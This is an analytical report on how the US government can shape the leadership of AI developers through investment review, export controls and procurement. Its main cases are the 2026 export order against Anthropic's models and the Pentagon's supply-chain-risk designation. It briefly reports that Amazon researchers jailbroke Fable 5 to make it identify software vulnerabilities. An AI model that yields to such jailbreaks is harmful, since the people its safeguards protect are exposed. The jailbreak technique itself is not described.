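TikTok once offered the government much more influence over its managers. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, had bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based video app with many American users, in 2017. In August 2020 Trump used that purchase as grounds to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. While negotiating with CFIUS to avoid a sale, TikTok created a subsidiary to hold American users' data and oversee content moderation. According to Lawfare, TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's directors. TikTok told Maryland legislators that CFIUS would approve these directors and vet the senior managers, who would have "no reporting lines to TikTok or ByteDance leadership". CFIUS would also set limits on the staff's citizenship and country of origin.

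A draft agreement from 2022 would have let agencies veto the hiring of any executive who helped lead the subsidiary, according to Gizmodo. Ama Adams, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Forbes (2023) that the draft's inspection rights and outside monitor were fairly typical, but that its language about a structure with "allegiance to the United States" was new to her.

Officials decided this was still not enough. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and a federal appeals court upheld the law that December. Debevoise's *National Security Update* (2024) explained that the judges deferred to the government's view that TikTok's plan left too little oversight and too many ties to ByteDance. Choosing the managers apparently did not reassure officials who doubted they could check what happened to the software.

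The deal that closed in January 2026 changed the owners. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), ByteDance would hold less than 20% of the stock in the new American joint venture, "choose only one director of the seven-seat board" and have no place on the security committee. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each took 15%. Fortune (2025) described a memo under which affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to get another 30.1%.

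The TikTok USDS Joint Venture announced that its board had appointed Adam Presser, formerly of TikTok, as chief executive. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, holds one of the seven board seats. David Scott, an executive at the foreign investor MGX, sits on the security committee, so the rule that excluded ByteDance does not apply to all foreign investors. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the venture licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data.

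It is unclear whether officials can veto the venture's directors or Presser's successor. When Trump approved the plan in September 2025, the law firm Thompson Hine noted that the underlying agreement was not public. Trump's order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), also provides for a separate CFIUS agreement with some investors, to give them a financial reason to follow the terms. The government could set terms this strict largely because Congress had passed a law that named ByteDance. No such law applies to the leading American AI developers.

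### Italy and Pirelli

Italy has intervened more directly in the choice of a chief executive. Its "golden power" law lets the government veto certain decisions by strategic companies or attach conditions to them. In June 2023 Giorgia Meloni's government used it on the tyre maker Pirelli. Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned group, was the largest shareholder, with 37%. Camfin, the holding company of Pirelli's longtime head, Marco Tronchetti Provera, had about 14%. The two shareholders had submitted a new pact between them for review.

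Under the government's decree, only Camfin could choose a candidate for chief executive. The decree also required four-fifths of the board to approve some strategic decisions and barred Sinochem from directing Pirelli's management. Officials justified the decree partly by pointing to the sensors in Pirelli's tyres, which can collect data about vehicles and roads. That summer Andrea Casaluci, a Pirelli executive, became chief executive, and Tronchetti Provera stayed on as executive vice chairman.

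The Italian government took the choice of Pirelli's chief executive away from the largest shareholder and gave it to a smaller domestic one, but did not pick Casaluci itself. CFIUS could seek a similar result by making a foreign investor promise not to vote on the chief executive. It could also act on an existing stake if new rights gave the investor control or a board seat, much as Italy acted when Pirelli's shareholders changed their pact.

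### Foreign money in AI developers

Foreign investors have put many billions of dollars into the leading developers and have received very little formal power.

| Developer | Foreign investors known to have bought in | Formal power over leaders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank, with about 11% at the end of 2025 and a further $30 billion agreed in February 2026; MGX | They cannot appoint directors, because the OpenAI Foundation does. Shareholders can remove some by a two-thirds vote. |
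| Anthropic | The sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore; MGX | They have no publicly known board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders elect the directors. |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Through xAI: the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman, MGX, and the Saudi firms Kingdom Holding and Humain | They have no publicly known board seats. Elon Musk holds most of the votes. |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Foreign holders of Alphabet's and Meta's listed shares | The founders can outvote them. |

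A developer can be careful about foreign buyers without an order from CFIUS. Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on security grounds when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in the company in 2024. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and the shares carried no voting rights.

An investor may have influence beyond its voting rights. In a 2025 memo that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf investors and warned that the hope of further investment could give them soft power. A company that expects to need another $10 billion from a fund next year may listen closely to that fund even if the fund has no board seat. CFIUS would struggle to write a condition that prevents this kind of influence.

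SoftBank is probably the most interesting case for a reviewer. Its stake in OpenAI is above 10%, the limit for the regulations' exemption for purely passive stakes, and it is also OpenAI's partner in building data centres. But a large stake doesn't necessarily give an investor control, and the Foundation's power to appoint the board is evidence against SoftBank having it. CFIUS neither confirms nor denies that it has received a filing, so outsiders can't tell whether it has reviewed SoftBank's investment or imposed conditions on it.

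### What CFIUS could ask of a developer

Suppose a Gulf state's fund offered Northlight, the fictional developer, $2 billion for 12% of its shares and a board seat. CFIUS could require the fund's director to be an American citizen and to leave the room whenever the board discussed model weights or safeguards. It could also require a security director like Mullen, demand a veto over the choice of chief security officer, and make the fund abstain from any vote on the chief executive. These conditions would all address risks created by the fund's investment.

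Removing Northlight's chief executive, Mara Voss, would be much harder to justify. CFIUS's authority covers risks that arise from the transaction, and Voss already held her stake in a foreign chip firm before it. The committee would have a better argument if Voss owed her job to the fund or if the deal let the fund dismiss her. Officials might still hint that a new chief executive would speed up approval, and a company desperate for the money might agree. Buyers sometimes make large concessions, as Nippon Steel did in 2025 when it gave the US government a golden share to complete its purchase of US Steel.

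Northlight could instead raise the money from Americans. It could also offer the fund a smaller stake with no votes, no board seat and no access to technical information, which would probably put the deal outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. So CFIUS can cost Northlight at most the difference between the fund's offer and the next best one. That difference could decide whether a struggling start-up survives, but a leading developer with many willing investors could do without one foreign fund much more easily.

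Foreign investment review gives the government the least influence over a developer whose foreign shareholders are all small and passive. CFIUS cannot review Musk's control of SpaceX as a foreign investment, because Musk is an American citizen. Hiring a foreign chief executive normally doesn't allow a review either, because a job is not an investment. A foreign buyer seeking a board seat could give CFIUS grounds for review, but a leader worried about the committee's conditions could refuse to offer the seat.

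## Can export licensing change who leads a company?

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. A developer can avoid investment review by turning down foreign money, but one that sells worldwide can hardly avoid export law. Export controls can put a company under enough strain that it changes who speaks for it, though they set no qualifications for a company's leaders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and a co-founder took over much of the negotiating from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A year earlier, American officials had told the Dutch government that a chipmaker in the Netherlands would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get relief from US export restrictions.

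### Licences, letters and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most American products do not need one. BIS keeps a control list of sensitive items and an Entity List of foreign organisations that generally cannot receive American goods or technology without a licence.

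BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that an "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, and a public rule often follows. The letters can be expensive. In April 2025 the chip designer Nvidia disclosed that a new licence requirement for its H20 chips, which officials had told it about privately, would lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion.

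If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, that counts as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to citizens, permanent residents or certain refugees.

The deemed export rule is the only part of this system that can directly affect who is able to lead. A chief scientist who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident cannot lawfully see controlled technology unless the employer gets a licence, which BIS can refuse. A refusal would work much like denying a security clearance, except that the work would not have to be classified. Amodei is an American citizen, so BIS could not have used this rule to keep him away from his company's models.

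Criminal penalties can also affect a leader personally. Someone who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison, and Commerce can bar a convicted person from exporting for up to ten years. An executive under such a ban could hardly run a company with customers abroad. But a leader can avoid these penalties by obeying the rules, so they mostly make companies comply with a letter even when they doubt it is lawful.

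### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already tense. According to the White House, officials had threatened the company with export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. Axios' *They screwed us* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the customer was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without being threatened. Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some people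 see this episode, rather than the later security scare, as the real cause of the order.

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities.

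The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, called Amodei to say a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Only a Commerce licence could restore it. In the letter, Commerce also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cited Bloomberg.

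Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Commerce had used a licensing rule to recall a product, apparently intentionally. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to come down, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

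Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious, saying the jailbreak had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the controls on similar grounds. But two government bodies that tested models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, according to the same official. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also causes harmless coding requests to be refused more often.

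Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

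In return, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also offered the government computing power for testing and earlier access to powerful new models. None of the published terms concern who runs Anthropic, but they limit that person's freedom to decide when to release a model.

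### Why Tom Brown took over the talks

Until June, Amodei dealt with senior officials himself. In April he met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in what the White House called a productive "introductory meeting", according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). He also took the first calls about the jailbreak.

Other people then did most of the talking. Anthropic sent three technical specialists to Washington. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer, spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company chose Brown and Sarah Heck, its head of policy, to lead the negotiations, hoping to make the conflict less personal. Heck had served on the National Security Council in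 Trump's first term. When Lutnick eased the controls in two letters in June, he addressed both to Brown.

During Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, officials criticised Amodei publicly and under their own names. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called him "an ideological lunatic", and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called him a liar with a "God-complex". In June the criticism came mostly from unnamed officials, who told reporters that Amodei was arrogant and had been unavailable when the White House called.

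Anthropic disputed this, saying Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House's call. The US official also told Axios that Lutnick reached Amodei before the letter arrived and that Amodei called back the same evening. That is hard to reconcile with the complaints that Amodei could not be reached, although they may have been about an earlier call.

There is better evidence that Amodei refused a request. Kahn cites a Politico report that he declined to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily and that Bessent told him this was "a bad decision". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also said that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can decline to withdraw a model while offering to repair it.

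Officials treated Brown more warmly. At a meeting of G20 ministers in September, Lutnick introduced him as one of Anthropic's founders and said he was excited about their conversation. The day before, when an interviewer asked whether he trusted Amodei, the chief executive, Lutnick answered by praising the company. "We trust Anthropic," he said, according to Axios' *Lutnick*. He added that the company had done what the government asked, and concluded, "So the answer is: Yes."

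Amodei was chief executive throughout and still is. Officials also remained willing to deal with him. On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by the president's supporters to make Amodei the public face of AI "doomerism". Three days later he had dinner with Trump, as reported in *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026).

The evidence that export controls caused the change of negotiator is suggestive, but most of it comes from anonymous sources. The timing fits, and Kahn's account gives a motive. But the dispute was about how a model behaves under attack, which Brown could discuss in detail with government specialists. One of Axios's unnamed sources gave this as the reason for his role and denied that anyone had replaced Amodei. No published letter contains a request for a different negotiator. The most likely explanation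 is that Anthropic made the change itself because Brown understood the technology and officials found him easier to deal with. If so, the government changed who negotiated with it without having to ask, but did not come close to changing who led the company.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

Commerce based its letter on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

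The letter went much further than the first provision suggests, covering Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on these grounds.

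On the second provision, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the Commerce Department had followed the statute's process for identifying an emerging technology, which includes public notice and consultation with other agencies. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had tested other developers' models to the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

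Most of the legal argument was about whether people who use a model receive any technology. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 types a request and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, as Harvard Law Review points out. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

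BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law. There would be little reason for the bill if BIS already had that power.

Commerce could reply that a determined user can extract much of what a model has learned. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Rozenshtein offers another argument, that a model might export technology each time it explains how to build a cyberweapon, because the regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. But this argument supports a rule limited to dangerous answers better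 than one that also blocks foreigners' harmless requests, such as for help with a spreadsheet.

Commerce's case was strongest for the small number of foreign employees who handle model weights, because giving someone the weights transfers the technology. It was weakest for ordinary customers, who were nearly all of the people the order affected.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

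Another challenger would have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A judge would also need to act quickly. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and few companies could get a final ruling in that time.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no order had been published. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, and it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a short-term step and said that such reviews were not sustainable. In early July it was still holding daily technical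 discussions with the government.

OpenAI had an easier choice than Amodei. It had not yet launched GPT-5.6 generally, so agreeing to wait meant a delay, whereas Amodei had to decide whether to withdraw a product people were already using. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a competitor that refused, so its leaders could reasonably have expected a letter of their own if they did the same, although no official is known to have threatened one.

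Complying early let OpenAI's leaders avoid a public fight and keep some control over the timing. It also left no written decision for a customer or a court to examine.

### Nexperia and the replacement of Zhang Xuezheng

American officials were more direct about the leader of Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, owns Nexperia, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia was not on the list, but it had reason to fear that the restrictions would soon extend to subsidiaries.

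In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry that keeping Nexperia's Chinese owner as chief executive was a problem, and that the company would almost certainly have to replace him to qualify for an exemption, according to records of the talks. The records became public that October in a ruling by the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies.

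On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law that lets the government secure essential goods in an emergency. His order did not remove Zhang, but for a year it let the minister block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management, including decisions to move assets or dismiss executives.

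The court suspended Zhang on 1 October, the same day three of Nexperia's senior managers asked it to intervene. After a hearing, it confirmed the suspension on 7 October, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote, and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under the control of an administrator. Nexperia's finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive.

The judges had their own reasons, including grounds to think that Zhang had a conflict of interest, because Nexperia was ordering more silicon wafers than it needed from a Chinese supplier he controlled. He had also tried to take away the finance managers' authority over the company's bank accounts. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. The American message did not remove Zhang by itself, but it gave Nexperia's managers and the Dutch government a strong reason to want him gone, since the company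 could lose access to American technology if he stayed.

Removing Zhang had serious consequences. In early October China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages. In November, as part of a trade truce with Beijing, Washington suspended for a year the new subsidiary rule that had threatened Nexperia, and Karremans suspended his own order on the 19th. The court's measures stayed in force even though the rule and the order were both on hold. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended while the investigation continued.

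### Licences that depend on a person

In their message about Nexperia, American officials tied relief from export restrictions to one person's departure. The order against Anthropic made the company's relations with the government more difficult while Amodei led them, but no published condition mentioned him. Companies will probably respond differently to these two kinds of pressure.

Suppose Northlight, the fictional developer, needs a licence to sell its newest model in Europe. If BIS says it will grant the licence once the chief executive, Mara Voss, leaves, the board knows what the government wants, can work out what it would lose by refusing, and has evidence to show a judge. If BIS lets the application sit for months while officials complain to reporters about Voss, the board has to guess what the government wants. It might replace her, send someone else to the meetings, change the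 model's safeguards, or wait. Anthropic sent other people to the meetings and changed its safeguards, and it got its models back without replacing its chief executive.

Officials can more easily defend a condition about a person when that person is the source of the risk that export controls are meant to address. Zhang controlled a company on the Entity List. Commerce had similarly strong grounds in 2018, when it lifted a ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that had broken export rules, after the firm agreed to replace its board and senior managers. Voss's stake in a foreign chip firm would give BIS at least an argument that she might pass technology abroad. Officials criticised Amodei for his attitude and his decisions, neither of which is an obvious reason to think a model will end up with a foreign military.

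Indirect pressure avoids this problem because BIS only has to justify restricting the model. Officials can therefore use it more easily against a leader they merely dislike, but it is less likely to remove the leader, since the company can often satisfy them in some other way.

### Michael's threat in October

In October 2026 Emil Michael suggested that the government might use export controls this way again. He had become a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, and was responsible for its relations with developers. A White House official had already mentioned export controls as a possible way to pressure companies. When an interviewer asked Michael whether they were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

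Michael cited older limits on encryption exports and on foreigners' use of certain technologies, and mentioned other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. As proof that the government would act, he said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its jailbroken model. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, the original report of the interview, presents his remarks as a warning to any AI company that does not cooperate with the government.

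The two provisions that Commerce used in June concern foreign military intelligence and technologies essential to national security, and neither mentions cooperation. If BIS wrote to a developer that had quarreled with the task force, the company could quote Michael to argue that the security grounds were a pretext. A judge might agree, but the company would probably have to keep its model offline in the meantime.

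Michael did not name any leader who should go, and his threat mostly concerns what leaders do rather than who leads. A chief executive who expects a letter within hours of saying no has good reason to agree to a delay or a test that they would otherwise resist. The threat is weaker against a developer that publishes its models' weights, because export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has already made freely available. BIS would therefore have to send its letter before publication. A leader who expected this might publish early, giving foreign hackers access to the dangerous model that officials wanted to keep from them.

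## What power does a government have as a customer?

Governments also buy a lot of technology, and officials can use those purchases to put pressure on suppliers. American agencies can decline to buy from a company, bar it from federal contracts for misconduct, exclude its products as a security risk, or order it to sell to the government. Only the bar for misconduct can exclude a leader by name. In 2026 the Pentagon used or threatened to use the other three against Anthropic after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow two military uses of its Claude models.

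### Declining to buy

An agency can generally choose its suppliers as freely as a private customer can, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). Standard federal contracts also let the government cancel for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong, if it pays for the work already done.

The US Constitution sets some limits on this power. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) concerned a Kansas rubbish collector who said he had lost his county contract for criticising the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that officials may not end a contract to punish a contractor's speech, although judges must weigh the government's interests as a customer. This protects an outspoken chief executive in principle, but it is hard to prove why an agency let a contract run out.

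A government that declines to buy from a company can press, though not force, it to replace its leaders by saying that new management would win back the government's business, as the Air Force did with Howard Hughes's aircraft company in 1953. A contract can also include a "key personnel" clause, which requires the supplier to get the agency's approval before replacing named staff. The Energy Department uses these clauses for the directors of contractor-run national laboratories. An AI developer might accept one for the engineer in charge of a project, but would have little reason to give a minor customer a say over its chief executive.

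### Suspension and debarment

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, lets an agency suspend a supplier during an investigation or debar it for a fixed period, usually up to three years. A suspension takes effect at once and normally lasts no more than 18 months, unless the government starts legal proceedings. Other agencies must generally respect either decision. The grounds include fraud, bribery, serious breaches of contract, and anything else that casts grave doubt on whether the supplier is fit to do government work.

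These rules apply to individuals as well as companies. An agency can hold an officer or director responsible for the company's misconduct if that person took part in it, knew about it or had reason to know. A debarred executive may not represent another contractor in dealings with the government, and bidders must disclose whether any of their officers or directors are debarred. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units and three former Boeing employees over documents taken from a rival, Lockheed Martin.

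Suppose Northlight, the fictional developer, billed the Pentagon for safety tests it never ran, and its chief executive, Mara Voss, knew. The Pentagon could propose to debar both of them from federal contracts. Northlight would have 30 days to respond, and under the regulation, officials should consider whether a company has disciplined the people responsible. The board would therefore have a strong reason to dismiss Voss, even without an order from the Pentagon, because it could present her departure as evidence that Northlight had reformed.

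Debarment can target individuals more directly than the other purchasing powers, but it is hard to use over a policy disagreement. Agencies may debar only to protect the government, not to punish, and refusing a contract term is not misconduct.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

A supply-chain risk designation lets the US government exclude a supplier without proving misconduct. Congress passed two laws that authorize these designations, and Hegseth, the defence secretary, used both against Anthropic.

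| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on Pentagon systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
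| What the exclusion covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy more generally |
| Where Anthropic sued | The federal trial court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which alone hears these cases |

Both laws concern a supplier and its products. Neither lets officials exclude a named executive or require a company to replace one.

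### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

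Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts.

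Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

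At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

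Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day Michael said publicly that there were no active negotiations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

### The Pentagon's reasons

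Michael set out the government's case in a memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic's restrictions went beyond the law and gave the company a veto over military operations. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations. He later explained that he meant a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the military would need to call them for an exception to one of the restrictions.

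An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the executive's question as a sign that Anthropic might make Claude stop working during a mission. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

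Michael had feared a shutdown, but Anthropic gave evidence in the lawsuit that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version of Claude that Anthropic had secretly altered. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other developer's, so their case depended on whether the government could trust the company.

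Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made the Pentagon's case better than Michael's memo did. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it decides which lawful uses of an essential system to allow. The Pentagon had reason to worry about this, because until early 2026 Claude was the only AI system that could run on its classified cloud. Michael said in May that the department would never again depend on a single model (Washington Technology, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

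This is a good reason to find other suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to stop a shipbuilder from using Claude in its payroll department.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

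The designation under section 4713 was outside her case. On 8 April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

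On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology in their posts, and Michael had written in his memo that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was part of the risk. Officials had first mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. They had kept negotiating after the designation, and by April they were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

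Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering hidden sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. The Pentagon had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had not explained why milder measures would fail. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written the risk assessment, although the Pentagon's rules gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

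A week later, on 3 September, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The section 4713 designation was still in force, so the post was accurate, though it sounded like defiance of the court.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's summary of the opinion, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to cover a supplier's control over how its product works. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the point about a shutdown, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes each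 new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberate deception, given the words around it, such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar point in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) about ordinary licence terms, which often restrict how customers may use a product.

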